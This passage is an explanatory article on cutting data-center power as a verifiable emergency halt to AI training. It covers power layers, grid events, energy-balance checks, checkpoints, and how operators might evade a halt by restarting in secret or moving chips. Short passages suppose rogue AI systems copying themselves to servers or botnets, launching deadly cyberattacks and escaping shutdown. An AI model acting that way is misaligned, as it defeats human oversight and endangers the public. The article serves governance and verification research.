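# Cutting power to a data center as a verifiable emergency shutdown of AI training

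## What is a verified power cut, and where does the idea come from?

A verified power cut is a way to show that a group of computer chips is not training an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The operator (the company or state body that runs the data center) disconnects the chips from every source of electricity. A verifier (an outside party such as a regulator, a rival state or an international inspectorate) checks that the power is off. Chips cannot compute without electricity, so they cannot train a model while the power stays off. Researchers who study how governments could police limits on AI development have proposed it as an emergency measure, and several proposals since 2024 keep it as a fallback for when gentler methods fail.

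### Chips, training runs and megawatts

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor built for the heavy parallel arithmetic that AI needs. Developers use these chips for training and inference. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The chips process an enormous amount of text or other data and gradually adjust the model's weights, which are its internal numbers. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests.

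Developers split training data among thousands of chips because no single chip could get through it in a useful time. The chips must keep sharing the adjustments they compute, which requires very fast links between them. Inference (running the trained model) has no such step because each user's request is independent of the others, so dozens of well-connected chips can serve a model efficiently. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few.

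The chips used in a large training run draw a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s and about 6 megawatts for 5,000, which is roughly what 5,500 American homes use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000. By these figures, each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draw a kilowatt or slightly more. A large training run therefore depends on a power supply big enough that an outsider might be able to measure it.

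### What "verification" means

In arms control, verification means the tools and procedures that give one party to an agreement more confidence that another is keeping it, usually by detecting violations. The standard precedent is START, the series of treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of each other's nuclear sites although neither trusted the other. Scher and Thiergart cite START's rules for continuous monitoring as a model for tracking what goes in and out of a data center.

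*Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists the purposes of verification as detecting violations, deterring them, and building confidence by letting parties demonstrate their own compliance. A power cut mostly serves the last purpose. The brief also explains why so many proposals focus on hardware. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but large-scale AI development needs physical machines, which outsiders can detect and count and governments can withhold.

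The analogy with nuclear weapons has an important limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out that computing power is far more dual-use than fissile material. Unlike a missile in its silo, an AI chip may be earning money or supporting a public service when someone proposes to switch it off.

### The "emergency chip shutdown" entry

Scher and Thiergart wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. They published it in November 2024 and again as a preprint in June 2025. The report centers on tables that list more than 70 mechanisms for locating AI chips and checking what they do. One entry, "Emergency chip shutdown", has two variants.

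In the simpler variant, the operator disconnects the entire data center from its primary and backup power supplies. The entry argues that chips without the power they need cannot be taking part in a large training run. It suggests that a verifier could use readings of the data center's power draw, along with knowledge of any diesel generators or other electricity sources on site, and could also use thermal imaging. Neither method requires an inspector to go near the chips.

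The other variant is a partial shutdown, in which the operator unplugs certain AI chips or servers and leaves the rest of the building running. The verifier confirms this with cameras or a physical inspection. If AI chips and ordinary servers differ enough in the power and cooling they need, readings from outside might be enough. The report also suggests that an operator could prove the chips are off by taking them out of their racks and stacking them on a table, since AI chips only work in racks with the right cooling and networking.

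The partial version exists because a full power cut can harm people who have nothing to do with AI training. Many data centers also hold non-AI compute, such as the servers and storage behind websites, payments and records, and a full cut shuts these down too. Scher and Thiergart conclude that operators should avoid co-location, which means housing AI chips and important non-AI machines in the same building.

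Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of unplugging a data center as "High" and estimate that it would take less than a year to put in place. "High" in their scheme means only that they know of no major technological hurdle. They also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. The entry is three sentences long and begins with the word "Trivially". The idea has a plausible physical basis, but the entry leaves the engineering open and names no instruments or inspection routine.

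In the body of the report, they also reserve the measure for emergency or temporary situations rather than everyday use, because AI systems could be producing great economic value or contributing to critical services. They spend far more pages on methods that would let permitted work continue.

Later proposals also treat a verified power cut as a last resort. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require parties to power off chips whose use nobody can verify, and to keep verifying that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt that rule and add complete shutdown of the facility, which they expect to remain reliable even when everything else leaves doubt. Barnett describes states that disconnect their own chips as a last resort and let inspectors from rival states confirm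 it, losing all their income from inference.

This agreement carries less weight because the authors are closely connected. All of them belong to MIRI except Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory and take their control regime from the MIRI draft. Their confidence also rests on an operator's ability to cut power to all the chips in a building from a single point. They acknowledge that they have not modeled how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. So they give a reason to think that the power can be cut, which is easier than showing a suspicious rival that it has been.

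### Why cutting power appeals to verifiers

MIRI's *Summary* of the report (2026) notes that most AI chips that can run a model can also train one, so an operator's word is not enough to show that its chips only do inference. Monitoring the chips may not be enough either, because training and inference use the same basic arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart estimate that an operator could make training look like inference by running it about 20% slower, a slowdown that a state could easily tolerate.

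Their general remedy is compute accounting, in which the operator shows what its chips were doing for enough of the time that the remaining hours could not add up to a forbidden run. The draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ of them per second, roughly 40% of its rated speed for typical training work, then 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ per second and reach the limit in 250,000 seconds, just under three days. About 126 such runs would fit in a year, so to rule out even one, the operator of that data center would have to account for more than 99% of the year's chip time.

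When the power is off, the chips can't run, so there is no chip use to explain and the verifier doesn't need to distinguish training from inference.

A verified power cut also appeals to the operator because checking that the power is off reveals very little. An inspector could learn what a chip is doing by reading its code, but code and model weights are among the most sensitive things an AI developer owns. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. The table compares the shutdown with some of the other methods that Scher and Thiergart list, using their ratings.

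| Method | What the verifier needs | New hardware | Feasibility and lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplugging the data center | Power readings, knowledge of on-site generation, possibly thermal imaging | None | High, under 1 year |
| Capping the data rate between groups of chips | Inspections and cameras | Networking equipment, no new chips | High, under 1 year |
| Matching power and network patterns to approved work | Temporary access to code | Sensors | High, under 2 years |
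| Re-running samples of declared training | Full training records, used inside a data center both sides trust | Possibly, for security | Medium, 1–5 years |
| Secure monitoring processors beside or on each chip | Trust that nobody has built in a back door | Yes | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Chips that can only do inference | Assurance that the chips really cannot train | Yes | Medium, 1–4 years |

The cap on data rates is the only alternative that, like the shutdown, needs neither code nor new chips, and its great advantage is that inference can continue. But it works only while training depends on fast links between large numbers of chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training, which spreads a run over separate sites with slower connections, may make the cap ineffective. A power cut does not depend on how models are trained.

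A verified power cut is also easy to confuse with a kill switch inside the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one such design, by the researcher James Petrie, in which thousands of small security blocks across the chip can each disable a piece of essential logic. Such chips would take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the ones already in use, whereas cutting the power works today on any chip in any building.

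A verified power cut provides no information about chips at other sites. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the policing of an AI agreement into three tasks, which are preventing the use of known chips to break the rules, keeping new chips from going missing, and finding hidden chips. A power cut helps only with the first. They roughly estimate that public information cannot identify the owners of on the order of a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far.

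### Proving a halt and forcing one

The name "emergency chip shutdown" can be confusing because it could also describe an authority cutting the power to stop an AI system whose operator refuses to stop it or no longer can. That involves much the same physical steps as a verified power cut, but the difficulties are different.

An operator that has agreed to halt and wants others to believe it can switch off its own power and show the verifier where the generators are. The hard part is providing convincing evidence, since the verifier has to allow for an operator that is only pretending. Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine a state with billions of dollars to spend on the pretense. An authority that forces a stop needs less proof because it cut the power itself, but it has to find the right machines and reach them in time, possibly against resistance and without a plan of the building.

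Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) discuss forced shutdown in Appendix A of *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Their examples are a data center running a rogue autonomous AI (one that no one controls) and an AI that a malicious actor is using for a large cyberattack. They judge that if AI systems are contained to data centers, shutting them down is "relatively technically straightforward". That seems right, since a data center is a fixed building with a finite number of power sources, but the appendix covers the point in one sentence, without engineering detail.

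The condition matters because Barnett and colleagues are unsure that anyone could shut down a system once it has copied itself to personal computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines). As topics for further research, they list switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Barnett later added that even these might fail, for instance because some data centers are shielded against such pulses. These problems don't apply to using a power cut to prove an agreed halt, because in that case the chips are in a building that both sides can identify.

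One situation can also follow the other. Scher and Thiergart sketch a future in which a rogue AI copies itself to rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. Governments shut down and delete every copy. The United States and China, each afraid that the other will race ahead, then agree to restrict new training runs. From that point, each needs a way to check what the other's chips are doing.

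## What must be disconnected before the chips lose power?

Data center designers try to prevent any single failure from cutting power to the computers. If the public grid fails, batteries take over at once and generators follow. An operator who wants to cut the power has to disconnect all three sources, and a verifier has to know that none is still connected.

### From the grid to the chip

A large data center takes electricity from the utility at high voltage, usually over at least two lines. A substation at or near the site lowers the voltage. Switchgear, a row of large circuit breakers in metal cabinets, divides the supply among the computer halls, and more transformers lower it to a few hundred volts.

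The electricity then reaches a transfer switch, which connects the equipment to either the utility or the generators. It next passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries power the equipment until the generators are running. Distribution units or overhead metal bars take the electricity to the racks, the tall frames that hold the servers. Power supplies in each rack convert it to direct current, and regulators beside each chip lower it to about one volt. Layouts differ, and at large sites the generators often connect at the main switchgear. Most racks also have two separate supply paths, so disconnecting only one leaves the servers running.

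What must be disconnected depends on where the batteries are. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, an incident review by the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three designs. In the centralized design, each uninterruptible power supply (UPS) serves 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment. The decentralized design puts many small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. The third uses a flywheel instead of batteries, with a clutch that quickly brings in a diesel engine. A site with 100,000 H100s, which draws about 130 megawatts, would need at least 26 of the large units or more than 30,000 of the small ones. With the small units, the chips would still have a few minutes of power after an electrician opened every breaker in the building.

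UPS batteries typically last one to fifteen minutes at full load. A standby diesel generator usually starts and takes over within ten seconds to a minute. Fuel tanks commonly hold enough for 12 to 72 hours, and tanker trucks can refill them for as long as the roads are open.

| Where the operator cuts | What loses its normal supply | What could still feed the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Utility lines or site substation | The whole site | Generators, any on-site power plant, UPS batteries |
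| One feeder from the main switchgear | A hall or building | Generators connected further down, UPS batteries |
| Both inputs of a transfer switch | The equipment behind that switch | UPS batteries, for minutes |
| UPS output | The racks on that supply path | The second path, batteries inside the racks |
| Distribution unit or overhead bar | A row of racks | The second path, batteries inside the racks |
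| Both power connections of a rack | One rack | Batteries inside that rack |

A cut works only if it lies between the chips and every source of electricity. Cutting near the grid involves a handful of breakers, but the verifier then needs a complete list of the power sources on site. Cutting at the racks makes that list almost unnecessary, but someone has to go to every rack and disconnect it. If each rack holds four servers of eight chips, 100,000 chips fill about 3,000 racks, each with at least two connections.

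### The emergency power-off button

Some data centers have an emergency power-off button, usually near the exit of a computer room, that overrides most of these layers at once. Pressing it opens the breakers that feed the room's computers and often its cooling. It also signals the UPS to stop supplying power, since live circuits would endanger firefighters or someone being electrocuted. The US National Electrical Code requires the button only in computer rooms that use an optional set of relaxed wiring rules, so an operator who follows the ordinary rules can leave it out.

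Operators dread the emergency power-off button because one press defeats all their redundancy and stops every machine in the room at once, without time to save its work. Restarting the machines in the right order can take hours. A visitor may press the button thinking it opens the door, so many sites put it under a cover or fit an alarm. According to Power Magazine, engineers set their UPS equipment with the same attitude, because switching to battery does no harm, whereas letting a rack lose power "costs everything".

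The emergency power-off button is a fast way to start a verified power cut, but it isn't enough on its own. It covers a single room, it may not reach batteries inside the racks, and staff can reset it soon after the inspectors leave. An operator with time to plan would do better to save the work, shut the servers down in order, and then lock the breakers open.

The order matters in a planned cut too. If staff open the grid breaker first, the control system treats the loss as a blackout and starts the generators. They therefore need to disable the automatic start and lock out the generators before they disconnect the grid, and isolate the batteries afterward.

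### What happened when data centers left the grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026), a white paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, lists, in order of escalation, six ways US authorities could stop an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. Shutdown by the data center's operator comes fourth. Disconnection from the grid comes last because it is the least precise and the most costly. The paper calls it "at best a weak backstop", partly because backup power keeps the facility running, as it did in two recent events the paper cites.

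Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, has seen at least four events that fit this description. The best documented began at about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, when a lightning arrestor (a device that protects equipment from voltage surges) failed on a 230-kilovolt line. According to NERC, automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, but voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

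The grid then lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centers, although the utility had not disconnected any of it. In the NERC presentation *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025) counts about 60 separate points where data centers dropped off, each losing between 2 and 85 megawatts.

The load left the grid mainly because of a control that counts disturbances. At many of the sites, three voltage dips within a minute moved the whole load to backup power until someone switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts then left the grid for hours. The computers kept their power throughout, and DCNN, a trade magazine, summarizes a vendor's study that found no customer outages. Someone watching only from the utility's side would have seen something much like a real shutdown.

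On February 17, 2025, roughly 40 data centers again switched to backup power at the same time after a high-voltage line malfunctioned, according to Blunt and Hiller (2026), *A New Threat to Power Grids*. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, puts the lost load at about 1,500 megawatts. NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

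That summer a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County. Gottlieb's blog post *Data Centers and Outages*, citing Virginia's environmental regulator, reports that data centers that depended on the substation ran on backup power for several days. This case is the closest to a deliberate disconnection because the grid supply was gone. It also suggests that the fuel in a site's tanks doesn't firmly limit how long the site can keep running.

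The largest event came on July 22, 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) traces it to a conductor that pulled loose from its sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line. Preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility, describe a loss of 2,970 megawatts and a second loss of 1,099 megawatts about a minute later. PJM gives a total of about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of Dominion's figures. The data centers moved back to the grid within 30 minutes. Dominion also found that one of them had fed electricity back into the broken line, so an open breaker at the utility's end does not guarantee that the wires beyond it are dead.

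These transfers were unplanned, but governments sometimes ask data centers to switch to backup power. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reported that during a heatwave that July, the US Department of Energy told East Coast data centers to run on their backup generators so that residents could use the grid for air conditioning. The request made sense only because data centers can keep running without the grid.

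All these operators wanted to stay online, and their equipment worked as intended. The events show that disconnection by the utility stops very little unless the operator cooperates or someone else can reach the generators, but they don't show that a willing operator would find it hard to stop. Whether a government may order such a disconnection is a separate, legal question.

### What a sudden cut does to the grid

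Power plants have to supply as much electricity as customers use, second by second. When a large load disappears, the turbines meet less resistance and speed up, so the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because less power flows through the lines. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment, cause power plants to disconnect and, in the worst case, lead to a blackout.

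| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Recovery | Frequency normal in about 4 minutes | Power imbalance back within limits in 9 minutes |
| Main response | Operators removed equipment that raises voltage | Operators turned down power plants and lowered voltage |

Worryingly, when the first group of data centers disconnected in the 2026 event, the voltage rose and made the second group disconnect too. Power Magazine blames shared reference designs. Companies copied the same protective settings from campus to campus, so the sites all react together. Still, PJM reports no significant effect on reliability, and it corrected the imbalance well within the 30 minutes that the rules allow.

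Earlier that year Mike Bryson, a PJM executive, had said he worried about losing 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts at once, in a passage of Blunt and Hiller's article that Christie reproduces in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. The July event fell within that range and caused no blackout. A grid as large as the eastern one could therefore probably lose a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) campus in a single step without a blackout. AI campuses already subject the grid to similar changes in demand. In Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), the head of an energy company compares a gigawatt data center to Boston, with half of the city's demand disappearing and returning within seconds.

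Halting many campuses in one region at once would disturb the grid more than halting one, and on a smaller grid the same loss of demand changes the frequency more. In these cases, it would be sensible to shut down in stages. Data center operators would first stop the computing jobs so that demand falls gradually, while the grid operator turns down power plants to match. Electricians would then open breakers that carry very little load. For example, shedding 10,000 megawatts in steps of 1,000, ten minutes apart, takes an hour and a half.

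Such a delay hardly matters when a state is proving that it has agreed to halt, but an authority trying to stop an AI system that is attacking hospitals might accept some risk to the grid to avoid it. Restoring power needs the same care, since NERC warns that a large load returning all at once can also destabilize voltage and supply.

Regulators are trying to make accidental disconnections from the grid rarer. In May 2026, NERC issued a "level three" warning about data centers. *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026) describes the warning as historic. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of the year. Rules on how long a data center must stay connected through a disturbance should follow in 2027. Those rules would reduce false alarms for a verifier who watches the grid, but data centers would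 still have their generators.

### Campuses with their own power plants

Everything so far assumes that the grid is the main supply and the generators are the reserve. Some AI developers have reversed this because a grid connection can take years. According to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), the research firm Cleanview counts 59 data centers, totaling about 90 gigawatts, with plans for their own power plants. The risk analysis firm Occam Edge tracks 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts announced, where on-site power would be the main supply. The energy investor Jigar Shah expects much of the off-grid total never to be built.

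The individual projects are very large. Amazon has begun work on GW Ranch, a campus in West Texas with up to 7.65 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, according to Mint's *Big Tech has it wrong*. Oracle plans 2.5 gigawatts at Project Jupiter in New Mexico, with fuel cells on site, but in July 2026 a state official rejected the pipeline that would supply them with gas. The first campus of OpenAI's Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Its developers have proposed a dedicated power plant for the campus.

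Elon Musk's company xAI took only a few months to set up the mobile gas turbines that powered its first Colossus data center, in Memphis. Colossus later connected to the grid, and its successor, Colossus 2, also uses gas turbines. Musk has said that Colossus and two nearby sites will need nearly 2 gigawatts, according to a magazine report in the AI Incident Database.

A campus like this may have no utility breaker to open, and it has more generating capacity than it needs. Mint points out that a company without a grid connection must install spare turbines because turbines break down. If a campus needs 1,000 megawatts and has 1,300 installed, switching off 300 still leaves enough to run the chips. Backup diesel generators may also have to be disconnected. Axios describes a small off-grid data center in Virginia that ran on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July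 2026.

Batteries can also be much larger at these sites, where they can absorb the abrupt swings in AI power demand that turbines struggle to follow. Microgrid Knowledge's *AI Demand Swings Could Jeopardize Both Co-located Energy Facilities and the Grid* describes the risk these swings pose to any campus that supplies its own power. These batteries typically store two to four hours of electricity at full output, compared with minutes for a UPS. A four-hour battery could run a tenth of the equipment for 40 hours.

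One advantage of gas for a verifier is that it arrives by pipeline and few sites can store much of it, so closing and sealing one valve may disable hundreds of megawatts of generating capacity. Diesel generators can't be shut off this way because their fuel is already in tanks on site.

### Closing the energy balance

A verifier can organize all of this with one equation, which holds for any data center at any moment:

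**grid supply + on-site generation + battery discharge = computing + cooling + losses**

Each term is in megawatts. "Losses" means the power that transformers, cables and UPS equipment turn into heat. Battery discharge is negative while the batteries are charging, and grid supply is negative if the site sells electricity. In a full shutdown, the verifier only has to show that each term on the left is zero, because the right side must then be zero too, whatever equipment is in the building.

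Grid supply is the easiest of the three to measure because the utility meters it. How much the other two matter depends on how much energy a forbidden training run would take. At about 40% of its rated speed, one H100 would need about 690,000 hours to reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the run would use roughly 900 megawatt-hours, regardless of how many chips shared the work. Newer chips would use less energy.

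At the site with 100,000 H100s, ten minutes of UPS power is about 22 megawatt-hours, or 2.4% of the energy for a forbidden run. A verifier can ignore that or wait for the batteries to run down. A four-hour battery at the same site would hold 520 megawatt-hours, more than half of a run, so it needs its own lock. Diesel tanks with 48 hours of fuel could supply over 6,000 megawatt-hours, enough for almost seven runs, so the generators deserve most of the attention.

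A verifier can start with an inventory of the site's generators. Each one has a plate showing its maximum output, and inspectors can count the machines and follow their cables. Public permits help because regulators often require operators to list their engines and turbines, but permits are not enough on their own. Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts* compared the permits for Colossus with other agency records and found a temporary rental fleet whose equipment differed from that of the permanent plant in the documents. The public record did not show how much spare capacity the site had. A list can also go out of date within weeks because new turbines can be brought in on trailers.

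The new grid rules could add another record, because the draft that Wharton summarizes would require owners and operators to register data centers of 50 megawatts or more that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or above. By the same calculation, 50 megawatts could support about 38,000 H100s, so much AI computing would fall below the threshold. A campus with no grid connection would not have to register.

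Inspectors can check for on-site generation by tracking fuel, even if they haven't found every generator. A large diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours per liter, so producing 900 megawatt-hours would take about 225,000 liters, or seven or eight road tankers. Inspectors can measure and seal the diesel tanks, watch the gate for deliveries, and read the pipeline meter for gas. They can't track solar panels or reactors this way from day to day, so the verifier has to lock the connection between those sources and the site.

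Locks and seals help a verifier confirm that the power stays off after an inspection. As a safety routine before working on high-voltage equipment, electricians open the breaker, lock it, test that the circuit is dead and then connect the conductors to the ground. At many sites they can also pull the breaker out of its cabinet. A verifier could follow the same routine and add numbered seals and a camera, as nuclear inspectors do. The ground connection is especially useful because anyone who tried to restore power without removing it would cause a short circuit.

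Running generators are also hard to conceal. Residents near the off-grid site in Virginia complained of burning lungs and 60-decibel noise. According to NRDC's *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid*, the proposed Abilene plant could emit more than 7.8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Exhaust and heat are good evidence that a big plant is on, but their absence is weaker evidence that every small generator is off.

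If the inspectors miss one 3-megawatt diesel generator, it could run about 2,300 H100s, which would take twelve and a half days to complete a forbidden training run. The verifier would have that long to notice the fuel deliveries or find the racks that still have power. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist, as it could here. The 2,300 chips would fill 72 of the site's roughly 3,000 racks, so inspectors who tested 100 racks at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one with power, provided that the operator could not switch it off as they approached.

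## What does a power cut do to a training run, and how easily could the run resume?

A power cut stops a training run immediately but destroys very little of it. The chips' working memory loses its contents, including the current version of the model, but the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) stays intact in storage. When the power returns, the operator can load the checkpoint and resume training. A verified power cut therefore only pauses the run, and the verifier needs some way to make sure the pause lasts.

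### What the chips lose and what storage keeps

During training, AI chips hold the model in memory that loses its data when the power is cut. The servers' ordinary memory does too, but drives keep their data without electricity. Developers therefore copy the state of a run to drives at regular intervals. These copies, called checkpoints, contain the model's weights, the running averages that the training method uses to adjust them, and a record of how far the run has got through its data.

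Cutting power to a whole building erases any backup copies held in memory. According to *GoCkpt* (2025), Google's PaLM run saved snapshots to memory every ten minutes and made full saves less often. Those snapshots help when a single machine fails, but after a building-wide cut the run has to resume from the last copy on drives.

Checkpoints are small compared with the machines that produce them. At about 14 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes up 5.7 terabytes, which fits on the drives of one server. A 10-gigabit-per-second line could send it to another site in about 75 minutes.

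### Large runs stop and restart all the time

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) shows that restarts are routine. During 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times, or roughly once every three hours. Only 47 of the stops were planned, and hardware caused most of the others. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, which implies that each interruption took up less than 17 minutes on average. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

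Larger clusters fail more often. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites figures for runs on around 100,000 chips, where something fails every 18 minutes and recovery stalls the whole job for about 10 minutes. These runs typically save a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps of 20 seconds, or about every 33 minutes. If failures come at random, only about one attempt in six would reach the next checkpoint, so a run that went back to its last checkpoint after every failure would hardly advance.

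Developers are therefore working on ways to replace failed machines without the others losing their progress. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that a system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, achieved 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 chips, despite 38,236 explicit failures. Hot-swapping of the kind *PHOENIX* proposes needs healthy machines to take over, so it can't keep a run going when the whole site loses power. But any developer that trains at this scale has had a lot of practice restarting runs.

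### How much computation an abrupt cut destroys

Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every N minutes and the power fails at a random moment. The run loses N/2 minutes of work on average and N minutes at worst. If the site performs R operations per second, the average loss is:

**lost operations = 30 × N × R**

For 100,000 H100s at 40% of their rated speed, R is 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The table compares the lost computation with a run of 10²⁶ operations, which would take this site 29 days.

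| Time between checkpoints | Average time lost | Average computation lost | Share of a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.006% |
| 33 minutes | 17 minutes | 4 × 10²² | 0.04% |
| 3 hours | 90 minutes | 2 × 10²³ | 0.2% |

The five-minute interval comes from *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes a cluster belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The cluster's storage system writes a checkpoint in a few seconds.

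In an agreed halt, the operator would save a checkpoint before cutting the power and lose nothing. Even when the grid fails without warning, UPS batteries usually last long enough for a final save, as long as they also power the storage. The losses in the table occur only when someone cuts off the batteries as well, for example with the emergency power-off button.

### Damage and cold restarts

Abrupt power loss rarely ruins AI chips. They stop producing heat when the current stops, so losing cooling at the same moment does little harm. Losing cooling while the chips are still running is more dangerous, although they normally slow down and then switch themselves off. Other parts are more vulnerable to power loss. Drives can lose data they had accepted but not yet written, and aging fans and power supplies sometimes fail when they restart.

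Restarting only the software is quick. In the *TierCheck* (2026) tests, one existing method took about 36 seconds to load the checkpoint and rerun the lost steps. On large clusters, reconnecting the chips to each other can take longer. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports 1,000 seconds for 2,048 chips, but *PHOENIX* cites a ten-minute recovery for a far larger cluster, which suggests that newer software is faster.

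A cold restart of the whole site takes much longer. Staff have to restore power in stages, circulate the cooling water, start the network and storage, and then boot and test the servers. A site with 100,000 chips has about 12,500 servers, so if one in 200 fails to start, technicians have about 60 to repair or replace. There are few public measurements of such restarts. A reasonable guess is that a well-prepared site could resume training within a day or so, while a site with damaged equipment might need a week or more. After months without power, restarting would probably take longer still, because batteries run down, coolant deteriorates and experienced staff leave.

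### How soon a secret restart would pay off

The verifier has gained time. Each day without power denies the site with 100,000 H100s about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Whether the operator is tempted to restart in secret depends on how much it could compute before others noticed and reacted. The power cut is a strong safeguard when:

**time to notice + time to respond < time to restart + time to finish the computation**

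The last term varies enormously:

| Computation still to do | On 10,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations (the last tenth of a 10²⁶ run) | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 9–10 months | 29 days |

The shortest times matter because the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations on further training of models that existed before the treaty took effect. A run that the treaty itself interrupted would probably be subject to this limit. At a very large site, the cold restart could take longer than performing 10²³ operations, so the restart would provide much of the verifier's warning time.

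But a government can break the legal limit without gaining an advantage, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the 10²⁴ limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. A government that risked a confrontation with its rivals would presumably want a much larger run, which would take weeks. The worrying case is a large run that was almost complete when the power went off, and the verifier may not know how much training was left.

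### Switching the same site back on

The simplest way to resume a run is to reconnect the power. Scher and Thiergart recommend security cameras inside data centers, preferably installed by the inspectors. Data centers already use cameras, but for verification the cameras should point at the chips, to show that nobody is adding, removing or modifying them. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to either periodic inspections or continuous monitoring.

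Periodic inspections would be too slow on their own. The United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). At that rate, any one data center could go months without a visit. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, but 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in seven hours.

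For the largest sites, the verifier needs an alarm that goes off within minutes if power is restored, and someone nearby who can respond. Cameras and seals on the breakers could provide the alarm, perhaps alongside power meters. The response is harder to arrange, because an inspector who sees the power come back on may have no authority to cut it again.

### Moving the chips

An operator could also leave the power off and move the chips to another site. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips amount to eight or nine truckloads by weight. The new site would need around 13 megawatts of power and a matching cooling system, which take much longer to arrange than the trucks.

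The draft treaty addresses this with a register of every cluster that has more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Each government would have 120 days to submit its register and move all such clusters into declared facilities. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. Governments would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, wait for approval, and let inspectors watch the move.

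A register alone wouldn't stop a quick diversion, because 10,000 H100s could complete about 30 runs of 10²⁴ operations in the 90 days between updates. Continuous monitoring of the gates, as under START, could detect the diversion sooner. Scher and Thiergart write that ordinary serial numbers aren't secure against a determined cheat, and they estimate that more secure chip identities would take one to three years to develop.

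Nuclear inspections show why watching declared sites isn't enough. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the original inspection system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments strengthened the system considerably. The stronger version has no known major failures, although Baker notes that only a few known attempts have tested the best systems.

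Another remedy would make stolen or relocated chips useless. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines a chip registry and custody records with offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless an authority renews its license. Scher and Thiergart think a firmware update might add licensing to some existing chips, but would be very unlikely to withstand a state's attempts to bypass it. Gates, cameras and chip counts look more dependable for now.

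### Continuing the run on many small sites

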